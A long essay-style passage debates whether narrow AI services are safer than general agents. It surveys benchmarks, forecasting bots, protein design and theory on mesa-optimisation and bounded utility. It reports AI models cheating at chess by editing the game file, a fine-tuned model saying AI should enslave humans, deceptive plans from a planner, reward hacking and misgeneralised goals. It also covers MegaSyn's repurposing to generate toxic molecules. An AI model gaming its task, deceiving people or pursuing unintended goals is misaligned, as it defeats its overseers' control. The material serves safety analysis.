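Dai also doubted that AI could supply the theory. Solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that arrived before people had made much progress on it might not help much. Shah saw no reason to assume this. He expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, and noted that they could train on a good deal of philosophical writing. Dai answered that science has even more writing, as well as experiments that show when a theory is wrong. He accepted that AI might acquire philosophical ability in the same unexplained way that humans did, but thought it risky to count on this.

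They also disagreed about whom the AI should obey. If it obeys ordinary users, competition will push companies to satisfy even users who don't care about philosophy or caution. If it obeys the companies, their leaders gain enough power that it might corrupt them. Shah hoped that most of the power would stay with careful overseers, and that governments would stop users from seriously harming others. He admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism.

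Christiano's case for better value-clarifying tools does not depend on settling these questions. He agreed with Dai that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating people's values. He expected AI systems to eventually take over designing better tools, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then if deployed systems were much better at manipulation than at clarification. He said that faster progress on tools that help people clarify what they really want "could be a huge win". He also suggested research on the pressures that corrupt values, and safer default settings for technologies that might manipulate people.

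Moral graph elicitation is an early example of such a tool, and participants said afterwards that they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them. But a skilful manipulator could leave people with the same feeling. A more informative test would be to interview the same people months later, using a different model, and see whether they arrive at the same values.

### How well does AI do philosophy?

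Tests of AI in philosophy mostly measure what people think of its answers, because there is no agreed list of correct ones. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked people to pick Dennett's real answer to a question from five answers, four of them written by the model. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-3 reasoned poorly by later standards, so a model can evidently imitate a philosopher quite well without being able to reason as he did.

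In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. This result is stronger because readers judged the quality of the advice. But the higher ratings could reflect better reasoning or more appealing writing, and the experiments on persuasion are good reason to take the second explanation seriously.

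Some philosophers who work on AI safety expect AI to help by mapping arguments. A user would ask a question and receive the possible views, the main objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers can spend a career on a small part of such a map and still make mistakes. An AI assistant could fill in much more of it without holding any philosophical views, and people would draw the conclusions.

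Dai replies that the map grows exponentially. If every point has five replies, the tenth round alone contains nearly ten million. Either the assistant would need good judgement to choose which branches are worth following, or its users would have to choose without having read the rest. Even philosophers who have read the same literature disagree about what it shows. Dai expects many people to give up and let the AI decide.

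Dai also notes that AI might speed up philosophy more than technology, because scientists often have to wait for experimental results and philosophers seemingly do not. That would weaken his own argument about which services arrive first. But the lack of experiments also makes errors harder to detect. Developers currently have only human judgement to train and assess philosophical AI with, and Dai warns that it may be easier for an AI to exploit the weaknesses of that judgement than to make real progress.

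## What happened when general-purpose models arrived?

Most of the experimental tools for judging persuasion and clarifying values run on general-purpose models. Such models barely existed when Dai, Drexler and Shah argued about services in early 2019. A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could attempt many tasks nobody had trained it for.

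Drexler expected specialised services to prevail. He thought packing every ability into one system would make no more sense than having one person do every job.

Shah agreed that services would come first, because systems assembled from designed parts tend to work sooner and need less computing power. But in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from data had overtaken the assembled ones, and he saw the same thing starting in robotics. So he expected a single integrated agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one. Dai expected narrow systems to take on dangerous jobs before any system could reason well enough to help protect people.

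### One model behind many services

Drexler's report could easily give the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest. By 2023 critics were pointing out how wasteful this would be. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general-purpose model costs $999 billion to train and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with a shared model.

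If the real figures look anything like this, a shared model can make services of very different difficulty possible within a short time. The order in which they arrive then depends more on who adapts the model, and for what, than on how much ability each service needs. This would weaken Dai's third premise, that a service which needs less ability arrives earlier.

The cost also concentrates development in the few firms that can afford the first $999 billion. Governments would have fewer companies to supervise, but a defect in one firm's model could spread to every service built on it. Specialisation would survive mainly because it saves money. A firm that only wants translations will shrink its adapted model until it is cheap to run, whereas someone who wants help running a company will probably pay for the full range of abilities.

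Drexler reviewed his report the same year. He admitted that he had envisioned specialised systems, and that language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. This weakened his argument that a single broad system would be too complicated to build. He also thought that general agents now looked easier to build, and that people would probably build them. But he thought the services model fit what had happened well, because developers were adapting general models to bounded jobs through further training and prompts. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than a set of task-focused ones.

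His reply works if a service only has to be narrow in its task. A translation service that runs on a general-purpose model still has broad knowledge and reasoning ability, and its owner could give it another job by changing a few lines of instructions. Developers no longer have to make do with narrow reasoners, so protective services are easier to build than Dai expected, and dangerous ones are easier to build too.

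### Specialists against generalists

Narrow and general-purpose systems competed early on in mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof and a second system for geometry solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of the problems.

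A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard with language models that read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limits. OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model, while Google had given its model some extra olympiad preparation. A specialist system from the company Harmonic also reached gold level on the 2025 problems, writing its proofs in Lean.

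Competitive programming allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI built a specialist from one of its own general models. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the systems' ratings on CodeForces, a programming contest website.

| System | Preparation for contests | Rating | Share of competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | None in particular | 1673 | 89% |
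| o1-ioi, model only | Further training on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, full system | The same, plus a hand-designed way of choosing answers | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | No hand-designed method | 2724 | 99.8% |

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi used a hand-designed method. It split each problem into its official subtasks and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It then ran the programs on 256 random inputs, grouped those whose outputs all matched, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It got 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points.

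OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold of about 360. It made roughly a thousand attempts at each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 attempts that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow one that was easy to get right and comparing their outputs.

Specialisation gave o1 a large advantage over the unspecialised version, but o3, the next general model, outperformed the specialised o1. Because o3 also had much more training, the result does not separate the benefits of generality from those of scale. It suggests, however, that a lead from specialisation may last only months.

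Hand-built methods can also help a weaker model catch up. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated, grouped and ranked programs in a similar way. With this method, gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, reached gold level on the 2025 informatics olympiad problems, which no open model had done before. The same approach would presumably work for a harmful task if the user could easily test the candidate solutions. Restricting only the most capable models would then give less protection than one would expect from comparing the models without such methods.

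Specialized models have remained more competitive in protein design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The company Onava made and tested 322 small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to attach to one of five targets. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 35 of them attached to their targets. The table adds computer test results from *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage.

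| Task | General-purpose model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Design small proteins that attach to a target (laboratory) | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment (computer) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold (computer) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein (computer) | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

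The laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison in the first row is rough. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and to choose which designs to test. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for a single target. An internal OpenAI model achieved the 43.7%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task.

The computer tests probably overstate somewhat how well the general-purpose models compare with specialist ones. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so newer specialist models might do better, and OpenAI's models may have memorised some of the benchmark material. OpenAI's models also remained weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Even so, it is remarkable that a general reasoner is competitive in a field where the specialist models have learned from decades of laboratory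 data.

Both kinds of system are used for content classification, which is a safety task. An online service that wants to block, say, instructions for self-harm can train a classifier on labelled examples, or it can give a reasoning model a written policy and ask whether each message breaks it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of the second kind, in October 2025, it said that moderators could change the policy without retraining the model. But it acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could be more accurate, and that reasoning took more time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI used small, fast classifiers to choose which material a reasoning model should examine more closely.

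Reasoning models have improved since then, so the accuracy gap may have closed. The division of labour still makes sense and fits what Dai said about training data. The specialist model does well when labelled examples are plentiful, and the reasoning model is most useful when the danger is new and nobody has collected examples.

### Did the dangerous services come first?

Forecasting is the closest thing to Dai's adviser on disruptive technologies that anyone has measured. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie. The score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be chance,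 though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier, that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September.

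The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgement than ones about economic statistics, because they often concern novel, one-off events. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, so parity is likely but not certain.

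Most of these forecasters are built on general models, so they are not narrow systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design as a leading general model with a program that guides it through a long research process. Cassi's system writes subquestions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Lightning Rod's *ai reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) presents a possible exception, a small forecasting model that runs on a single graphics processor. The company says the model performs strongly compared with much larger systems, but the company also sells it.

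The strongest technical results came a little later. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

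A service resembling Dai's adviser reached professional standard some months before AI found the weaknesses in cryptography. Although this seems to contradict his ordering, the two achievements are at very different levels. The forecasting bots had matched good human forecasters, while the mathematical systems had solved problems that defeated every mathematician who tried them. If both are measured against a gifted human, AI reached that level in mathematics first, at the 2025 mathematical olympiad.

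The forecasting contests also test only part of the adviser's job. A typical Metaculus question from spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The answer arrived within months, and a person had already decided the question was worth asking. Nobody has shown that a forecasting system would raise a question about the woman with the violent husband in the earpiece example without being prompted.

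Commercial incentives also drive progress on this kind of question. Alexander met a company founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That case may not be typical, but markets reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, so correctly predicting how a technology will have changed family life by 2045 won't make anyone rich this year. This evidence seems to support Dai's argument that the market neglects some protective abilities.

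Dai's premise that dangerous work needs only narrow ability has a more mixed record. It fits biology fairly well, since RFdiffusion could design proteins in 2023 without any understanding of society. Its uses are mostly medical, but the same kind of skill could help someone design a toxin. The premise fits cryptography less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI mainly develop general-purpose models and probably did not use a narrow technical optimiser to make their discoveries. Mathematics may have advanced so quickly because a computer can verify a Lean proof, which lets a system practise on millions of problems without a human judge. This explanation favours Dai's comparison with NP over his claim about how much general reasoning each task needs.

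In cryptography, the defence came first. The US standards agency NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist future quantum computers, in August 2024, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. Cryptographers developed this protection over many years without a general AI reasoner, and the remaining problem is getting everyone to adopt it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, did not plan to finish switching until the first half of 2027. Nobody can issue a replacement standard for human judgement, so this case provides little evidence about the human safety problems that Dai cared about most.

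Dai had also expected it to be hard to keep dangerous services out of general use. For now, it is easier because development is concentrated in a few firms, and two companies could simply decline to publish. But the two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will too, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind.

### From tools to agents

Drexler's defence of the services model assumes that people will keep giving general models bounded jobs. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition works against this. A tool AI supplies information and leaves people to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea in AI safety, gave the example of Google Maps. It scores possible routes and shows the best one for the driver to accept or ignore, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and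 then drive the car.

Gwern's economic argument is that people are slow. According to Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, but a rival who removes the overseer doesn't face that limit.

Overseers can also become less useful as AI improves. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

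Gwern also argues that agents will be more *intelligent* than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Similarly, medical researchers who let a trial stop early can often reach the same conclusion with far fewer patients. He adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when action is unhelpful should perform at least as well as any tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

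The proof compares only performance, but people proposed tool AI for safety. Many of the actions in the argument about intelligence are also harmless in themselves. A system that decides which part of a photograph to examine closely is not pursuing a goal in the world, and neither was o3 when it wrote a slow program to check a fast one. Some critics add that most of a language model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of text, and that agency is a small addition to this. Gwern replies that agents wrote the text, so the models learn to plan by imitation. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, people were connecting it to a computer's command line.

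The economic argument seems harder to answer. Drexler expected delays from human oversight to matter mainly in tactical work that needs quick reactions, and thought people would keep making the important strategic decisions. He also expected customers to want oversight because it leads to better behaviour. This is plausible for a surgeon or a city planner. But a panel judging a new technology spends most of its time weighing the facts, so by Amdahl's law it can't get much faster unless AI does the weighing, which is the part that most needs human judgement. A ministry will be tempted to let AI do it if rivals are making their decisions in a day.

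### Building the protective services first

If the order in which AI services are developed depends partly on who pays for them, people can try to change it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up applications that would help humanity survive the arrival of advanced AI. Some would improve understanding, such as tools for forecasting, fact-checking and philosophy. Others would help rival groups cooperate, for instance by negotiating agreements or verifying treaties. A third group would deal with particular dangers by automating AI safety research, strengthening information security or screening for dangerous pathogens.

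The research organisation guesses that extra effort might bring forward products that companies already want by only weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. It does not expect to bring any important application forward by decades. Even a small gain could mean that a defence is ready before the threat it addresses. Suppose that AI will be able to design a dangerous virus 24 months from now, and that a system able to recognise such designs in orders for synthetic DNA will be ready in 27 months. Speeding up the screening system by four months would make it ready first. Delaying the virus designer by four months would also work, but every capable developer would have to agree, whereas one group can speed up the defence by itself.

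Forethought suggests several ways to do this. Developers could collect training examples, such as records of mistakes in important decisions, and create tests that let systems practise automatically. They could also build hand-designed procedures around existing models. The next general model may make these procedures obsolete, as happened with o1-ioi, but a lead of a few months could be valuable if it came during a dangerous period. Supporters could persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective work. They could also remove obstacles to adoption, which would be the most useful step for post-quantum cryptography.

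Better data and tests will help least with Dai's adviser on unprecedented technologies. Researchers could train a model only on text written before some date and ask it to predict the effects of an invention that came later. That would at least show whether it could notice effects that experts of the time missed, though there are few such cases to test it on.

Some of the proposed tools could also be dangerous. Forethought warns that better coordination might help a small group seize power and keep it. Technology for making binding commitments could let people extort others with credible threats, or lock in humanity's choices before anyone is wise enough to make them.

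Forethought believed that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be concentrating on such applications. There is little evidence yet of what the proposal itself has achieved. In its funding appeal, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought says the paper informed a call for fellows by the Future of Life Foundation. Forecasting, the most mature application on the list, owes much of its progress to companies that can sell accurate forecasts or trade on them. The wardens, claim checkers and systems for finding common ground are still mostly research projects, and researchers have hardly begun to test whether AI can do philosophy well.

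## Can a narrow optimiser be dangerous?

Protective services are of limited use if the narrow systems around them are themselves dangerous. A narrow optimiser could cause harm in three ways. Someone could misuse it, someone with good intentions could ask it for something useful and cause harm by acting on the result, or training could give it a goal that extends beyond its task. Only the third involves anything like an aim of the system's own, so proving that narrow optimisers have no aims of their own would not rule out the other two.

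### Misuse of a narrow tool

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores their predicted properties, including toxicity. To prepare their talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had it seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn produced 40,000 substances in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

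The researchers made none of these molecules and chose not to narrow down the list. They wrote in their 2022 paper about the exercise that the idea of misuse "had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

MegaSyn is narrow in task, knowledge and reasoning ability, but it still did the design work for a risk-increasing service. This is good support for Dai's second premise. Making the software narrower wouldn't have helped, because a drug designer needs to predict toxicity to avoid it. To find treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's, the company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as a well-known nerve agent. Urbina told Scientific American that the new run was no different from the company's earlier work.

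It is less clear how much closer the list would bring anyone to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into working weapons. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect a design tool, not that the particular molecules were toxic. That seems right. If design was never the main obstacle, a tool that makes design easy adds less danger than the figure of 40,000 suggests.

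But AI may also reduce the practical obstacles. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes specialised models, trained on biological data instead of ordinary language, that increasingly predict results that used to require long series of experiments. The same model can help someone design an antibody against influenza or make a virus more infectious.

Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues suggested vetting users and offering such models through an interface that limits what people can request. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation might be premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. Vetting and request limits control who uses the tool and for what, so they would be just as necessary if MegaSyn worked exactly as its user intended.

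### A harmful answer to a harmless request

Dai gave the example of a well-meant request to a planner to cure cancer. He asked why being a bounded service would be enough to stop the planner from producing a plan that causes human extinction.

Suppose that the planner searches for an hour and scores each plan by how many people will have cancer in 2060. Screening, vaccines and new drugs might reduce the number to 10 million. A plan that killed everyone would reduce it to zero, the best possible score. People would stop such a plan if they knew its purpose, so a version that deceived them would score better than one that didn't. The planner then prints its answer and halts. It meets the definition of a service, but that definition doesn't limit what happens when somebody carries out the plan.

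The planner's output includes deception because the search found a higher score that way, not because the planner wants anyone dead. A queen sacrifice appears in a chess program's analysis for the same reason. Convergent instrumental goals can therefore appear in the output of a system that has no long-term goals.

Bostrom had made a related point about tool AI in *Superintelligence*. He expected a powerful search to find solutions that its users had not intended, and warned that a sophisticated enough search might also start to manage itself like an agent, for instance by planning to get more computing power. Some people hoped to avoid the dangers of agents by building software that "simply does what it is programmed to do". All software does that in a trivial sense, but even ordinary programs often fail to do what their programmers intended.

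In one experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the successful designs looked at first as if it should not work. It turned out to be a crude radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers, so it satisfied the score exactly without generating a signal of its own.

Shah replied to Dai that people could inspect the plan. This is persuasive for the cancer example, because a reader who reached the step that kills everyone would reject the plan. Bostrom considered a similar safeguard for "genies", systems that carry out one command at a time. Such a system could show its user the predicted results and wait for confirmation before starting.

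These safeguards work less well when the output is hard to understand. Bird and Layzell could examine the finished circuit but still needed a careful investigation to discover what it was doing. A molecule that cures a tumour but damages the patient's heart 20 years later looks much like one that cures it without that damage. People have to rely on testing for such outputs, as drug companies do now, and tests can miss slow or rare effects.

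In the same discussion, Peter McCluskey doubted that Drexler would allow the request. He thought "cure cancer" was too broad a goal to count as safe, and that Drexler wanted people to break it down into smaller jobs. Finding molecules that attach to a certain protein, for example, doesn't involve considering whether to kill everyone. After rereading the report, McCluskey decided that Drexler did expect some services to be able to plan for dangerously broad goals, but that senior decision-makers would have access to them and would probably restrict everyone else's access. If so, safety depends on how well those decision-makers judge what to ask for.

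### What optimisation removes

Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task can make it less dangerous. People often assume the opposite, because a stronger search is more likely to find a perverse solution. But just as a competitive race car can't carry a load of passengers, an efficient translation system will not be able to plan a route for a vehicle, because that ability would use computing power without improving the translations.

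The argument applies to objectives that are limited in space, time and scope, and to scores of roughly this form:

score = value of the result − cost of the resources used − cost of unintended effects

When a score penalises computation, optimising harder for it leaves less room for knowledge, modelling and planning that the task doesn't require. Drexler writes that optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers could even set the penalty above the real cost of computation to squeeze out unwanted abilities. The system may then lack the planning ability it would need to form a perverse plan.

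He uses the same reasoning to limit Bostrom's claim about convergent instrumental goals. Bostrom's argument covers goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and making it more intelligent would not give it one, so gathering resources for later would only waste effort.

This is a good argument about abilities that are irrelevant to the task, but many harmful abilities are relevant to it. Predicting toxicity was part of MegaSyn's task. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. Harder optimisation would make it better at holding a lonely person's attention, which is the ability people might worry about. Almost any ability is relevant to an objective as broad as that of Drexler's unbounded money-making system. Given access to the internet, it could bet that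 a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make sure that it does.

Penalising unintended effects in the score is also difficult, because somebody has to decide which effects count. A penalty on deaths would rule out the cancer planner's plan that kills everyone, but not one that keeps everyone permanently sedated. Drexler would use models of human approval to decide which effects count, but those models are least reliable for plans with broad effects.

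General-purpose models have also weakened Drexler's argument. He assumes that developers save money by leaving abilities out, but a service that runs on a full general-purpose model keeps all the abilities he argues it would lose.

### Loopholes, and the need for practice

Donald Hobson, commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, rejected the claim that a planning process looking for strange plans will typically not find any. "The Box is FULL of Holes!" he wrote, adding that nobody knows how to tell what counts as a hole. He gave the example of a car-cleaning robot that is scored by how little dirt it leaves on the car and can do well by stripping the paint. Its designers can add a penalty for damaged paint and another for soaked seats, but they cannot know when the list is complete.

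Shah answered that finding a loophole is different from being able to use it. He assumed that competence in a domain requires experience in it. A car-washing robot's first attempt to break into its own scoring system would fail, and training would make further attempts less likely because the robot cleaned no cars during the attempt. The robot would need many failed attempts to get good at breaking in, but training would stop it from trying almost immediately.

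Hobson thought that an algorithm so easily trapped would not be very intelligent or useful. People can notice that a good plan probably exists, work it out and succeed on the first try. AIXI, a theoretical ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, could do the same, and would play perfect chess in its first game if it knew the rules. Shah replied that nobody has any idea how to build something like AIXI. Hobson accepted that small steps of training probably can't reach most of the really dangerous escapes, but he did not want to rely on that.

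Shah and Hobson were describing different kinds of system. Shah's argument depends on learning by trial and error within one domain. Hobson's applies to a system that can use what it learned in one domain in another, which is close to the definition of general reasoning.

### Why a Go program doesn't look for more computers

Another commenter in the discussion, ESRogs, proposed AlphaZero as a test case. This DeepMind program reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and more computing power would make it stronger. ESRogs asked whether AlphaZero, if its developers simply kept training it, would eventually decide to break out into the physical world to get more computing power.

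ESRogs thought a Go program could become far better than any human without trying to acquire more computing power, and several features of Go explain why. On each turn the program can only choose one of the 361 points on the board or pass, so it has no way to send an email or rent a server. It searches only Go positions, so it never evaluates a plan for acquiring computers. Its developers set how long it searches. Every game also ends with a clear result, so the program can learn to play better from the games alone.

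Minsky's imaginary chess machine turns everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Only its task is narrow. It has information about the world and can act in it. The danger therefore comes from what the machine can represent and do, and the narrow task provides no protection.

A Go program could still exploit a fault in its own software. ESRogs allowed that some sequence of moves might crash the program, but expected crashes to appear long before anything like a deliberate escape. An old student competition, described by Joel Lehman and colleagues in a 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, supports this guess. The programs played tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and one evolved player learned to make moves enormously far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to store a board big enough to include the move and crashed, so the player won. A single odd move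 was enough to earn the reward, so evolution could find it by accident. Taking over a data centre by choosing points on a board would require a long series of steps, with no reward until the end.

A fault in a game-playing program can also have no effect outside the game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Hobson was right that even very strong systems have weaknesses, but KataGo's only made it lose at Go.

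The result is different when a general reasoner plays. In 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to win at chess against a very strong program, and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to cheat, for example by editing the file that recorded the position, though nobody had suggested it. The task was as narrow as AlphaZero's, but these models could act on the computer as well as the board. They also didn't need the practice that Shah's argument requires, because they had already learned about files and commands from other material. Shah's answer to Hobson therefore holds up well for systems trained on one narrow domain, but poorly for a general-purpose model working on a narrow task.

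ESRogs ended by asking how much less bounded than Go a task can be before the system stops keeping to it, and how general a system people can make by combining such focused parts. The Palisade result bears on the first question. A little access to the surrounding computer can be enough for a system to stop keeping to its task, if it has the knowledge to use that access.

### Goals that training leaves behind

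The optimiser discussed so far pursues the score its developers wrote, but training can also produce a system that searches for something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, calls a learned system that does its own internal search a mesa-optimiser. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced humans, who plan ahead for aims of their own and sometimes decide not to have children.

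In a simpler example, developers train a program to find the door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The program may learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training record is the same either way. If it has learned to look for red things, it will still navigate skilfully in a maze with blue doors, but it will go to the wrong place.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why internal search should be more common when tasks are varied. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits. A system might face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own approach. Training can tune a separate response for each kind, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. The optimisation available in each situation is then

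(P − f(x)) / N + x

Tuning has to be divided among all N kinds of situation, but the full search ability is available in each one. Suppose that training supplies 1,000 bits and that it takes ten of them to produce one bit of search ability. With 5 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 200 bits for each and search alone gives 100, so tuning is better. With 50 kinds, tuning gives 20 bits for each and search still gives 100. Search becomes worthwhile when there are more than ten kinds of situation.

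A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few fixed rules, so it needs no internal search. Go and chess have far too many positions for that. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the tasks developers train each system on, and mention a collection of AI services as one way to do this without giving up general capability.

They call the formula a toy model and describe a case in which restriction fails. A program trained to solve one very long maze could memorise every turn, but a method for solving any maze may take less space to store, and training tends to favour compact solutions. Training could therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze.

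A system may also develop internal search if its task involves predicting people. People pursue goals, so predicting them well may require representing how they search for ways to reach those goals, and the system could use the same machinery itself. Two of the services Dai wanted, value clarification and persuasion support, consist largely of modelling people across an enormous variety of situations, which a molecule designer does not need to do. By this reasoning, the protective services are more likely than many dangerous ones to develop internal search.

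Later experiments support parts of this account. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network able to play chess well without a hand-written search would have to learn something like one. Five years later Google DeepMind trained a network that chose moves without a hand-written search and reached grandmaster level in fast games against people online. Erik Jenner and colleagues then examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, another strong program. In selected positions, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. So a narrow task with enough variety can produce internal look-ahead. But Leela looks ahead only to later positions in the game, and searching over them gives it no goal outside chess.

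An experiment has also shown directly that a system can learn the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Here too, the mistaken goal had no effect outside the game, because the agent could only run and jump.

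Shah expected that integrated systems trained for bounded tasks would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he said he would still worry about inner optimisers. The worry is more serious for services adapted from general-purpose models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as the code.

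Hostile answers are weaker evidence of danger than hostile plans, and the experiment did not show the model pursuing a goal over time. But the experiment does show that narrow training can change a broad model's behaviour far outside the task. The same training could not have had this effect on a program like MegaSyn, which generates molecules and has no behaviour outside that task to change.

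## Does limiting a system's goal and time horizon keep it safe?

A general-purpose model keeps its broad abilities even when its job is narrow, so some researchers would limit its goal instead. They might give the goal a maximum score or a deadline, or train the model only on the immediate results of each action.

### Three kinds of "bounded utility"

A utility function gives every outcome a score, and a maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected score. In the discussion below Ngo's post, Shah said that a service could be a rational maximiser as long as its utility function was bounded. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it could raise its score by seizing more resources. Holding back would be irrational by its own utility function, but seizing them seemed unsafe and hardly compatible with using bounded resources.

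Shah answered that it would go ahead. He hoped that no way of seizing and using a great many resources would be worthwhile within the bound, which he said was a limit on time, not on the highest possible score.

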